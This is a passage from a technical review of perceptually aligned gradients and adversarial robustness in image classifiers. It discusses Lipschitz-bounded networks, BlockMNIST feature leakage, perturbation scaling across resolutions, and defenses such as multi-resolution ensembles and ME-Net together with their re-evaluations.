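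The theorem describes an exact optimum for two classes, which a trained network only approximates. Taken literally, it predicts edits that blend two people's faces, because in a finite dataset the partner of a face without glasses is a photograph of someone else wearing glasses. The edits that Serrurier and colleagues published in 2020 were mostly around the eyes, so the trained network had presumably learned something smoother than the exact optimum. The theorem does not explain why that smoother function would mainly change the glasses.

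### Results from clothing to ImageNet

In the 2022 experiments, Serrurier and colleagues compared bounded networks trained with the hKR loss with ordinary networks of similar architecture. They used VGG-style networks for Fashion-MNIST and for 22 labels in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They used ResNet-50 for ImageNet and for images of cats and dogs. The bounded versions used GroupSort and orthonormalized weights instead of ReLU and batch normalisation.

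The gradient maps are scored on fidelity and instability. Fidelity measures how well the gradient's strength in a random fifth of the image predicts how much the class score falls when noise replaces that fifth. Instability is one minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images, so lower is better. Each table cell gives the bounded network's score first.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Fidelity | Instability |
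|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.6% / 88.5% | 0.156 / −0.001 | 0.59 / 0.91 |
| CelebA, "moustache" label | see below | 0.244 / 0.052 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 96% / 98% | 0.091 / 0.080 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 67% / 75% | 0.240 / 0.004 | 0.60 / 0.74 |

The bounded networks did better throughout, though only slightly for fidelity on cats and dogs. But both measures favour smooth networks. If a score changes almost linearly with the image, its gradient will predict the effect of hiding pixels, whether or not people can recognise anything in the gradient.

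Bounded networks lose more accuracy on harder tasks. The loss was eight points on ImageNet, and a bounded ResNet with twice as many parameters recovered three of them. On CelebA, the bounded network correctly classified 84% of smiling faces and 88% of non-smiling faces, compared with 90% and 95% for the ordinary network. It detected 86% of moustaches, compared with 47% for the ordinary network, but produced far more false positives. Training took three to six times as long.

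Each image in BlockMNIST, a dataset from Shah and colleagues, contains a digit and a block that carries no information about the class, so a gradient that reflects the class should fall on the digit. In both the bounded network and an adversarially trained one, less than 1% of the strongest 5% of gradient entries fell in the uninformative block, compared with 42.5% in an ordinary network.

The comparison with human attention used ClickMe, a set of maps in which people marked the parts of ImageNet photographs they considered important for recognition. The score is the rank correlation between the gradient's strength and these maps, divided by the typical agreement between people.

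| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| Bounded ResNet-50, hKR loss | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Larger bounded ResNet, hKR loss | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The bounded networks even beat the one trained to match such maps, which is strong evidence of highlighting. The comparison with adversarial training is less informative because the adversarially trained network had probably been trained against very small perturbations. It lost only about one point of accuracy, whereas the L2-trained ImageNet network of Boreiko and colleagues lost 18.

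To test image generation, Serrurier and colleagues computed the gradient once, at the original photograph, and moved the image along it by 5 to 20 times the distance $|f(x)|$. On CelebA, this opened and closed mouths and added moustaches and hats. This test is more demanding than PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step.

On ImageNet, the same procedure produced no significant change of class. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that this is because transport plans are hard to define among 1,000 classes. The settings may also have contributed, because they gave the transport terms much less weight on ImageNet. The margin $m$ was 0.05, compared with 18 for cats and dogs, and the weight $\lambda$ of the hinge term was 500 instead of 10. Still, following the ImageNet network's gradients for many steps produced recognisable goldfish and butterflies, so these gradients do contain class features.

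### Whether the bound or the loss aligns the gradients

The 2020 paper comes closest to testing the effect of the loss. Serrurier and colleagues trained bounded networks of the same design with three different losses to detect eyeglasses in CelebA photographs, and compared them with an adversarially trained ReLU network. They then pushed each photograph just across the decision boundary and looked at what changed. The accuracies under attack are for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

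| Network and loss | Clean accuracy | Attack of size 2 | Attack of size 5 | Change needed to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 98.0% | 32.1% | 13.2% | Barely detectable |
| Bounded, cross-entropy | 94.5% | 79.0% | 32.8% | Visible but hard to interpret |
| Bounded, hinge only | 97.2% | 80.8% | 29.5% | Visible but hard to interpret |
| Bounded, hKR | 96.1% | 88.6% | 56.4% | Structured, around the eyes and nose |

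All three bounded networks had the same Lipschitz bound, so the difference between them must come from the loss function. But the hKR network was also the most robust, so photographs had to change more to cross its decision boundary, and larger changes are easier to interpret. Using the same perturbation size for every network would have separated the effect of the gradient's direction from the effect of how far the images moved.

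Anil and colleagues had already found readable gradients without a transport loss. They plotted the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on MNIST digits for each of the ten possible target digits. The plots were interpretable for a bounded network with three hidden layers, trained without adversarial examples, but not for an ordinary network. Networks with an L-infinity bound and a hinge loss gave similar results. The transport loss is therefore unnecessary on MNIST, although a few digits judged by eye are weak evidence about photographs.

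The two losses are also less distinct than their names suggest. Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by a factor $\tau$ before computing the cross-entropy. For small $\tau$,

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\tau}{2}\, y f(x),$$

and minimising the right-hand side is the transport problem without the hinge. At $\tau = 0.1$, raising a correct score of 1 lowers the loss 95% as fast as raising a score of 0, so training continues to widen margins that are already safe. At $\tau = 10$, the figure is 0.009%, and training concentrates on images near the boundary. "Cross-entropy" can thus mean something close to the transport loss or something very different, depending on a setting that papers often leave at 1.

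Most plausibly, aligned gradients need both a Lipschitz bound and a loss that keeps widening margins under that bound. The transport loss widens margins directly, but nobody appears to have compared it with cross-entropy at several values of $\tau$ in networks matched for robustness.

### Larger bounded networks

Bounded networks have since grown far beyond ResNet-50. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters. Ordinary attention has no simple Lipschitz bound, so they mixed information between positions by shifting parts of the feature map sideways, which preserves lengths exactly. Certified accuracy kept improving as the models grew. They evaluated the models on clean and certified accuracy, which do not measure gradient alignment.

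*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) extends such constraints to transformers, but its robustness test used small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Under L2 attacks, the constrained network lost accuracy more gradually than an unconstrained one with similar clean accuracy.

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing experiment. They trained networks with cross-entropy under a range of Lipschitz constants, which is equivalent to training 1-Lipschitz networks at different values of $\tau$. In one series, the network whose confidence best matched its accuracy had a constant of about 32, far above the small values at which cross-entropy approaches the transport loss. Plotting the gradients across such a series would show whether alignment fades as the constant rises.

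## Dataset, resolution and amount of training data

With bounded networks, a single gradient was enough to add a moustache to a face but not to change the class of an ImageNet photograph. Such differences are hard to interpret because researchers who move from small images to ImageNet usually also change the resolution, the number of classes, the architecture and the perturbation size.

The remove-and-retrain experiments of Shah and colleagues varied the architecture along with the dataset. After ordinary training, the pixels with the strongest gradients were more informative than those with the weakest on SVHN, no better than random ones on Fashion MNIST, and mostly worse than the weakest ones on CIFAR-10 and ten-class ImageNet. The networks for SVHN and Fashion MNIST were fully connected, while those for the other two datasets were ResNets, so the architecture could also explain the apparent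 decline from simple to complex images. With three other convolutional architectures, DiffROAR at $k = 20\%$ was about −5%, 2% and 1%, so its sign can depend on the architecture too.

### One architecture on three datasets

Srinivas and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they used a ResNet-18 throughout and always compared its gradient with a diffusion score.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 64 by 64 | Full ImageNet |
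|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Source of the networks | Trained for the study | Trained for the study | Pretrained by other researchers |
| Gradient in the main comparison | Sum over all class scores | Predicted class | Predicted class |
| Excessively robust networks included | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similarity to the score as robustness grows | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Rises |

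The two ImageNet columns share their classes and architecture. Their results may differ because the full-size networks were never robust enough for alignment to decline, which is a simpler explanation than an effect of resolution. Srinivas and colleagues trained excessively robust networks at 64 pixels but not at full size, so their results do not show whether alignment also peaks at full size.

The rise, at least, appears on all three datasets, which is good evidence that it does not depend on small images or having only ten classes. The explanation for it has narrower support, because Srinivas and colleagues measured sensitivity along and off the image manifold only on CIFAR-10.

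### What a perturbation size means at another resolution

Suppose that $g$ classifies 32-by-32 images. One can turn it into a classifier for 224-by-224 images by averaging each 7-by-7 block of pixels first:

$$f(x) = g(Ax),$$

where $A$ does the averaging. To change one averaged value by $v$, the cheapest attack changes all 49 values in the block by $v$. The L2 length of that change is $\sqrt{49v^2} = 7v$, while its L-infinity size is still $v$. An L2 attack on $f$ therefore has to be seven times as large as one on $g$ to have the same effect, but an L-infinity attack can stay the same size.

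Each of the 49 pixels gets $1/49$ of the gradient with respect to their average, so the gradient's L1 norm stays the same and its L2 norm falls by a factor of 7. A gradient penalty moved from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet would therefore need a different weight if it uses the L2 norm, but not if it uses the L1 norm.

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein followed this rule, raising the L2 perturbation sizes used in training from 0.25 and 0.5 on small images to 1.75 and 3.5 on Restricted ImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues trained at 0.314 on CIFAR-10 but at only 1 on Restricted ImageNet, where the rule would give 2.2. Santurkar and colleagues followed the rule in training (0.5 and 3.5) but not in generating images, where they used 30 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on the larger images, instead of the 210 the rule would give. Adjusted for resolution,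 their CIFAR-10 images could therefore change about five times as much.

Averaging 49 pixels also makes random noise seven times weaker, so the noise level of 0.5 that Kaur and colleagues used on ImageNet hides about as much of the picture as a level of 0.07 would on CIFAR-10. Srinivas and colleagues trained their diffusion models with a noise level of 1.2 for images 64 pixels wide and 0.5 for images 32 pixels wide. By the same reasoning, these levels are similar, because 1.2 at the larger size corresponds to 0.6 at the smaller one.

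The rule is only a starting point, because a real ImageNet network also uses fine detail that averaging would remove, and an attacker can change that detail too.

Datasets differ in how tightly they frame their objects, and so in how much of each image is background. Cropping a photograph changes the background's share, but shrinking it does not. If the object fills a quarter of the frame and the background reveals nothing about the class, the best possible classifier has a zero gradient on the other three quarters of the image, whereas the diffusion score is generally nonzero there. Similarity to the score is therefore a poorer test of alignment on loosely framed photographs.

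High resolution also makes it harder to generate a single coherent object. On Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues found that new features often looked like a transparent layer over the original picture, and that one image could contain several dog heads. They attributed this to the large number of pixels combined with the L2 limit, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

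### An uninformative block beside a digit

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a classifier should use. Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST so that these pixels would be known, and Serrurier and colleagues later used it to test their bounded networks. Each image consists of two 28-by-28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it gives no information about the class. The block on top is chosen at random with equal probability.

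Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the uninformative block, almost none of their predictions changed. The networks were therefore using the digit, so one might expect their gradients to fall on it.

Only the robust networks, a ResNet-18 trained against L2 attacks of size 2 and a fully connected network trained against attacks of size 4, had gradients concentrated on the informative block. The ordinary networks' gradients were strong on both blocks, consistent with the 42.5% share that Serrurier and colleagues measured for the uninformative block.

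Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They argue that an ordinary network's gradient for an image highlights the places where informative features appear in other images as well as in that one. They tested this with a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. Ordinary networks trained on it had gradients concentrated on the digit, with almost nothing in the lower block. The architecture and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the data.

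A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the network applies the same digit detector $h$ to both blocks and adds the results:

$$f(x) = h(x_{\text{top}}) + h(x_{\text{bottom}}).$$

If the digit is at the top, the lower block contributes $h(\text{lines})$, which is the same for every image and so cannot help or hurt the classification. Ordinary training does not push $h$ to be flat at that point. Its slope can stay steep because adding the strokes of a digit to the lower block would make the image look more like one with a digit there. An attacker can exploit this slope, so adversarial training has to reduce it. In BlockMNIST-Top, the network doesn't need a detector for the lower block.

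The leaked gradient is a correct derivative, because drawing a digit in the uninformative block would change the score. It is misleading only if someone takes it to show which parts of the image the network used. Shah and colleagues found the same leakage with other pairs of digits, with all ten digits, and with five other explanation methods, including SmoothGrad. Averaging an ordinary network's gradients over noisy copies of the input can therefore produce a cleaner picture that still highlights the wrong block.

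They also proved a version of the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their theoretical dataset, the informative block can appear in any of the first $d/2$ positions but not in the other $d/2$. They showed that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally strong in all of the first $d/2$ positions and zero in the rest. The proof establishes only that such a classifier exists, but a network trained in their experiment with ten-entry examples did have this pattern.

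### What the dataset allows a gradient to show

Srinivas and colleagues turned the idea behind BlockMNIST into a general definition. They divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the class. The distractor, like anything else that all classes share, cancels out of the best possible classifier's gradient, so that gradient is non-zero only on the signal.

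One experiment tested whether robust networks behave similarly by placing a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and adding noise to either the letter or the digit. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a network trained against L2 attacks.

Some datasets have no distractor. In a broad collection of photographs, the background often helps to predict the class, so even the best classifier's gradient would cover the background. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that one can't expect gradients to pick out an object there. A gradient that spreads over the sea behind a ship may correctly describe the data, although a person looking for the ship would call it poorly aligned.

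The same applies to objects that tend to appear together. When Augustin and colleagues used a robust Restricted ImageNet network to increase the "fish" score, a person appeared in the picture. Many of the training photographs show an angler holding a fish. Such a gradient passes the generation test in that it produces what the class looks like in the dataset, but it doesn't separate the fish from the objects that often appear with it.

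### Robust training on images from outside the dataset

Augustin and colleagues also changed the data directly. Alongside ordinary adversarial training, they trained the network to remain undecided about unrelated images, even under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_i} L(z, y)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_o} L(z, \text{uniform})\Big].$$

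The target in the second term is an equal probability for every class. The unrelated images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures, except for Restricted ImageNet, where they came from the ImageNet classes it leaves out. The method is called RATIO.

To compare the generated images, they took test images that all their networks misclassified, changed them within an L2 limit to raise the probability of a chosen class, and judged the results by eye. The table compares networks trained on the dataset's own images with the same L2 limit, 0.25 for small images and 1.75 for Restricted ImageNet. The limits for the attacks were twice as large.

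| Dataset | Adversarial training: clean, attacked | RATIO: clean, attacked | Generated images with RATIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.7%, 63.0% | 96.8%, 64.8% | Clearly better |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0%, 65.0% | 93.5%, 70.5% | About as good as adversarial training at 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8%, 37.3% | 74.4%, 42.4% | Often better |
| Restricted ImageNet | 95.5%, 36.7% | 95.5%, 43.0% | No clear difference |

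SVHN is the most informative case because the two networks were almost equally robust. The adversarially trained network mostly added distortions, while the RATIO network produced plausible digits. Adversarial training with a larger perturbation of 0.5 also produced good digits, but lowered clean accuracy to 94.4%. On SVHN, RATIO's unrelated images therefore had much the same effect on generation as the larger perturbation, with less loss of accuracy.

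A related method, ACET, attacks only the unrelated images and trains normally on the dataset itself. On CIFAR-10 it still gave 52% accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.5, and the images generated with it contained recognisable class features. A network can therefore acquire aligned gradients, as judged by the images it generates, without training on attacked images of the classes it has to recognise.

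A likely reason is that the second term removes ways to reach high confidence without showing a class's features. When an attack started from an unrelated picture, the adversarially trained networks assigned high confidence to a class before any of its features were visible. The RATIO networks usually did so only as the features appeared, so an attack had to produce those features to succeed.

The choice of unrelated images can also make results worse. On CIFAR-100, the method often failed for the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". Augustin and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the unrelated images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains many people, so training taught the network to be undecided about pictures very similar to those it was supposed to generate.

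### Examples per class and training at scale

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same resolution and the same number of training images, and Augustin and colleagues trained on both with the same architecture, schedule and perturbation sizes. The generated images were worse on CIFAR-100. They attributed this to CIFAR-100 having a tenth as many examples per class, which makes it harder to learn what each class looks like, especially when several classes are kinds of tree. However, CIFAR-100 has both fewer examples per class and classes that are more alike, so the comparison does not show how much more data alone would help.

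Researchers have since trained robust networks on far more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained a large CIFAR-10 network on 500 million samples, including 300 million different synthetic images. The network classified 93.7% of clean images correctly and 73.7% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

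The researchers then examined the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, or roughly 280, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

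This is indirect evidence of aligned gradients, because most of the attacks in AutoAttack follow the gradient. The changes were also strikingly small. Tsipras and colleagues had used an L-infinity limit four times as large, about 32/255, to make their CIFAR-10 images. But the judges were a few members of the research team, and they judged only images that the network misclassified, including about 630 that it had misclassified before any attack. The study also did not repeat the test with a network trained on less data, so it can't show that the additional data improved the gradients.

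In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a robust version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on more than 5 billion samples from DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned web images. They attacked the images throughout training, first at an L-infinity size of 4/255 and later at 8/255. Without training specifically on ImageNet, the model correctly classified 60.0% of its images under attacks of size 4/255. The best earlier robust CLIP model in their comparison, which had been adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, reached 42.5%.

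Wang and colleagues also built a model that answers questions about images on top of this one and continued the adversarial training. When they attacked it at 16/255 to make it output a sentence about selling stocks, parts of that sentence seemed to appear as writing in the image. Captions of web pictures often repeat text that appears in the picture, so the model may have learned to associate written words with those captions, much as a CIFAR-10 classifier associates antlers with deer. The evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected themselves. They had no model trained the same way on less data, so the effect may not depend on scale.

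A search found no measurements of either model's input gradients, and no experiment that varied only the amount of training data and measured alignment. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the same architectures on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, so they already have suitable networks for such an experiment. It would need a different reference from the diffusion model that Srinivas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. That model belongs to the EDM family, which also produced some of the synthetic training images, so a network might match its score simply because it was trained on images from that family.

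## Aligned gradients in models with little or no robustness

Researchers often take recognisable attacks as a sign that a network is robust. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) hypothesised that if attacks on a model usually produce changes people can interpret, the model is also robust. Their own classifier may well be a counterexample, a model whose gradients pass a test of alignment although small attacks easily change its predictions.

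### One image at four resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan made copies of each CIFAR image that were 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, enlarged them to the same size and stacked them, giving the classifier 12 input colour channels instead of three. They also added random noise, shifts of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour, and compared this to the small, involuntary movements of the human eye. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet, on these stacks without adversarial training.

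The network's layers then vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on each layer and found that an attack which makes the final layer answer "car" for a dog leaves most earlier layers answering "dog". Averaging the layers' scores would let one layer with an extreme score outvote the rest, so they combine them with a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
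2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives the class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest remaining score, and predict the class for which this is largest.

When CrossMax combines separate networks of equal quality, its last step uses the median instead. Suppose three such networks score "dog" and "car" as (5, 2), (4, 1) and, after a successful attack on the third, (0, 20). Averaging gives 3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "car", so "car" wins. With CrossMax, the first step changes the scores to (0, −3), (0, −3) and (−20, 0), and the second leaves them unchanged. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car", so "dog" wins.

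Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated recognisable images by starting from a uniform grey square and taking 400 gradient steps towards a CIFAR-100 class. An adversarially trained network and an ordinary one both classified the generated apple as an apple, whereas apples generated with either of those networks were classified as apples only by the network that had produced them. When they started from photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 128/255, a pear became two apples by gaining an edge down the middle, and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain. They published four generated images for each of the 100 classes, so the result does not rest on a few selected examples.

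Some of the smoothness probably comes from the stacking. If shrinking a picture averages its pixels, the gradient from the smallest copy is uniform within each 8 by 8 block of the original image. Only the full-size copy can add pixel-level noise. The random shifts and noise probably add to the smoothness, as in the images of Kaur and colleagues. This would explain why the gradient favours large shapes, but not why they form an apple.

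### The re-evaluation

Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured robustness with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, using L-infinity perturbations of size 8/255. Their best model without adversarial training, a vote among three of these ensembles, scored 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained network on the public leaderboard scored 42.7% on CIFAR-100.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (first posted in November 2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that gradient masking had inflated the defense's robustness scores. The loss surface they plotted around a test image was full of spikes. Holding the random choices fixed made it much smoother but left a local minimum that could trap an attack. They also altered the classifier so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack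 found one only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real classifier were poor evidence of robustness.

They blamed the random processing and CrossMax. The sorting step in CrossMax passes the gradient only through the scores it selects, and the selection can change abruptly as the image changes. Attacks that accounted for both problems were far more successful. The table gives results for one ensemble, which Zhang and colleagues trained with the published code and tested on 100 images per dataset.

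| Test at L-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best of the adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that its code let perturbations build up over successive rounds to as much as 160/255, an error Zhang and colleagues acknowledged. With properly limited attacks on a stronger version of the model that uses 54 layers, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This result is compatible with the corrected figures because the models and attacks differed, and both are far below the robustness originally claimed for the defense.

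Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model, because they changed what people saw. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model that the image of a house showed a road and that the image of the sea showed a mountain. If such cases were common, robust accuracy would understate how well the model matches human vision. But two images and a restricted choice of answers are not enough to tell how common they are. Zhang and colleagues found that some changes in their own adversarial examples were interpretable, including a cat that became more like a dog, while others did not seem to be.

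The ensemble therefore passes the generation test, but its small perturbations are only sometimes recognisable. One likely reason is that over the 400 steps of a generation run, directions that look like noise keep changing and partly cancel, while directions that add class features accumulate. A small attack needs only one harmful direction, which may look like noise.

The ensemble is a counterexample to the claim that recognisable images guarantee high robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is not a trustworthy signal of robustness. The ensemble doesn't refute the weaker claim that aligned gradients come with some robustness, since an ordinary network would score about 0% in the same test. The CIFAR-10 network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at 1/255 also had recognisable gradients but little robustness.

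### ME-Net and training on incomplete images

Zhang and colleagues name *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) as an earlier case of the same kind. This defence sets randomly chosen pixels to zero and fills the gaps with an algorithm that looks for a simple global structure in the image. Yang and colleagues train the classifier on several reconstructions of each photograph and process each test image in the same way. On CIFAR-10, they reported 40.8% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 without adversarial training, and 52.8% with it.

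*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested ME-Net with attacks that accounted for its randomness. Under these attacks, accuracy without adversarial training was 13% or 15%, depending on the reconstruction algorithm. ME-Net with adversarial training reached 32%, below the 40% or more that the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone.

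They then removed the random processing and attacked the classifier alone, a ResNet-18 trained without adversarial examples. They still could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, and they found its gradients "highly interpretable". This case is in one respect cleaner than the multi-resolution ensemble, because the gradient comes from a plain network with no random steps or voting. But the evidence for alignment is weaker, because they only inspected the gradients and did not measure them.

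Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that the algorithm used for this network produced reconstructions almost the same as the incomplete images. So the network had in effect trained on photographs with random pixels missing. This resembles training on random noise, which gave the CIFAR-10 networks of Srinivas and colleagues both some robustness and better-aligned gradients. ME-Net's classifier therefore looks like another weakly robust network rather than an exception.

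A second defence in the same paper used ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Its designers had shown that raising a detector's score without limit produces a recognisable image of the class. With stronger attacks, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 55% to 37% when the detectors classified images by themselves, and from 30% to 11% when they only checked an ordinary classifier's answers. The detectors' images were recognisable in both cases, so they did not indicate how robust the whole system was.

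### Recognisable images from ordinary CLIP models

A model with no special protection can also produce recognisable pictures if one changes how the picture is represented. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, start from ordinary CLIP models and look for an image that matches a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". They don't adjust the pixels directly. Instead, they write the image as a sum of components at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224:

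$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r R_r P_r\Big),$$

where $P_r$ is a component $r$ pixels wide, $R_r$ enlarges it to full size, and the tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. They adjust all the components at once for 100 gradient steps. The resulting volcanoes, city views and flags are easy to recognise, and their brightness varies across spatial scales much as it does in natural photographs.

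The full-size component could represent any image by itself, so the sum does not restrict which pictures are possible. It changes the path that gradient steps take. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient for component $P_r$ is $R_r^\top g$. Leaving the tanh aside, one step of size $\eta$ on all the components changes the image by

$$\eta \sum_r R_r R_r^\top g.$$

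Suppose a row of four pixels is the sum of components one, two and four pixels wide, each enlarged to full width by copying, and the gradient for the row is (3, −1, 2, 0). The four-pixel component contributes the gradient itself. The two-pixel component adds up each pair and contributes (2, 2, 2, 2), and the one-pixel component adds up all four values and contributes (4, 4, 4, 4). The image therefore changes in the direction (9, 5, 8, 6). The original gradient alternated between high and low values, while the new direction brightens the whole row with only slight differences between pixels. Summing the components multiplies the gradient's average by seven and leaves the differences within each pair unchanged.

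Experiments confirm that the raw gradient is not enough to produce coherent pictures. When Fort and Whitaker optimised the pixels directly, they got the noise-like patterns typical of ordinary networks. Using three CLIP models together and averaging over randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image added some structure but no coherent scene. Coherent pictures appeared only when they optimised components of the image at all resolutions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had earlier added these techniques one at a time while generating a picture of Cambridge. Noise gave a hint of structure, random shifts made the shapes of buildings visible, and multiple resolutions made the picture fully recognisable.

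The alignment thus comes largely from how Fort and Whitaker represent the image and average the gradients. But the smoothing is the same for every caption, so it cannot explain why one picture shows a volcano and another a Swiss flag. That information must come from CLIP's gradient, where finer noise normally hides it. Some CLIP models were also much worse generators than others, for no obvious reason, so their gradients must differ in how much usable information they contain.

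Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that small changes to the pixels still easily fool CLIP. They suggest that the ability to generate images might indicate robustness, but their results count against this unless the test uses the raw gradient. Direct Ascent Synthesis is therefore a counterexample only if "aligned gradients" means that some gradient-based procedure produces recognisable images. These CLIP models do not meet the definition of Kaur and colleagues, which involves following the input gradient itself.

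### Training the gradients directly

The most direct way to look for a counterexample is to train a network to have aligned gradients and then test whether it is robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did this with the objective

$$L(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_t(x),\; g(x,t)\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $g(x,t)$ is the direction in which the gradient for class $t$ should point. The second term depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length, and training uses only unaltered images.

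In the simplest versions, the target points from the photograph to an image that represents the class, so $g(x,t) = r_t - x$. Here $r_t$ is an arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the image most similar to $x$ in a limited sample of them. Another version uses a diffusion model, and its target is the model's score for class $t$ minus the score for images in general. Unlike the reference that Srinivas and colleagues used, this target leaves out what the classes have in common.

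Ganz and colleagues checked alignment by applying large perturbations to test images to move them towards each class, then inspecting the results by eye. Class features appeared with all the targets but not after ordinary training. The networks also became more robust, so they are not examples of aligned gradients without robustness. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, with L2 attacks of size 0.5 and L-infinity attacks of size 8/255.

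| Training | ResNet-18: L2, L-infinity | Vision transformer: L2, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.9%, 0.0% |
| One image per class | 46.6%, 13.5% | 15.5%, 0.2% |
| Class average | 47.3%, 11.2% | 13.7%, 0.2% |
| Most similar image | 42.1%, 7.5% | 13.9%, 0.2% |
| Diffusion model | 55.4%, 24.0% | 61.0%, 22.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 60.8%, 19.6% | 43.0%, 8.1% |

The transformers with representative images as targets come closest to an exception. Ganz and colleagues judged their gradients to be more aligned than those of the ordinary transformer. These models had almost no robustness to L-infinity attacks but resisted some L2 attacks. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit in the table, so a weakly robust network could easily resist the L2 attacks but not the L-infinity ones.

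The class-average target also suggests why robustness increased. These class scores meet it exactly:

$$z_t(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-r_t\|_2^2 = r_t\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|r_t\|_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|_2^2.$$

They describe a classifier that picks the class whose average image is nearest. The last term is the same for every class, so it does not affect the choice, and the difference between any two scores is linear in the image. The objective therefore rewards scores that change smoothly and depend on large-scale patterns, which makes small attacks less effective. The trained network can match this target only partly, because comparing photographs with ten average images would not reach the network's 81% clean accuracy.

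The experiment shows that training for these particular gradients brings robustness, but it doesn't show that all aligned gradients do. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had a network that was not robust, although its gradients resembled the image in magnitude while their signs flipped from pixel to pixel.

### Adding one function to every class score

A construction by Srinivas and Fleuret gives an exact counterexample for tests that use class-score gradients. Take any network and add the same function $h(x)$ to all its class scores. The probabilities do not change, because the extra factor cancels:

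$$\frac{e^{z_i(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{h(x)}\,e^{z_i(x)}}{e^{h(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}} = p_i(x).$$

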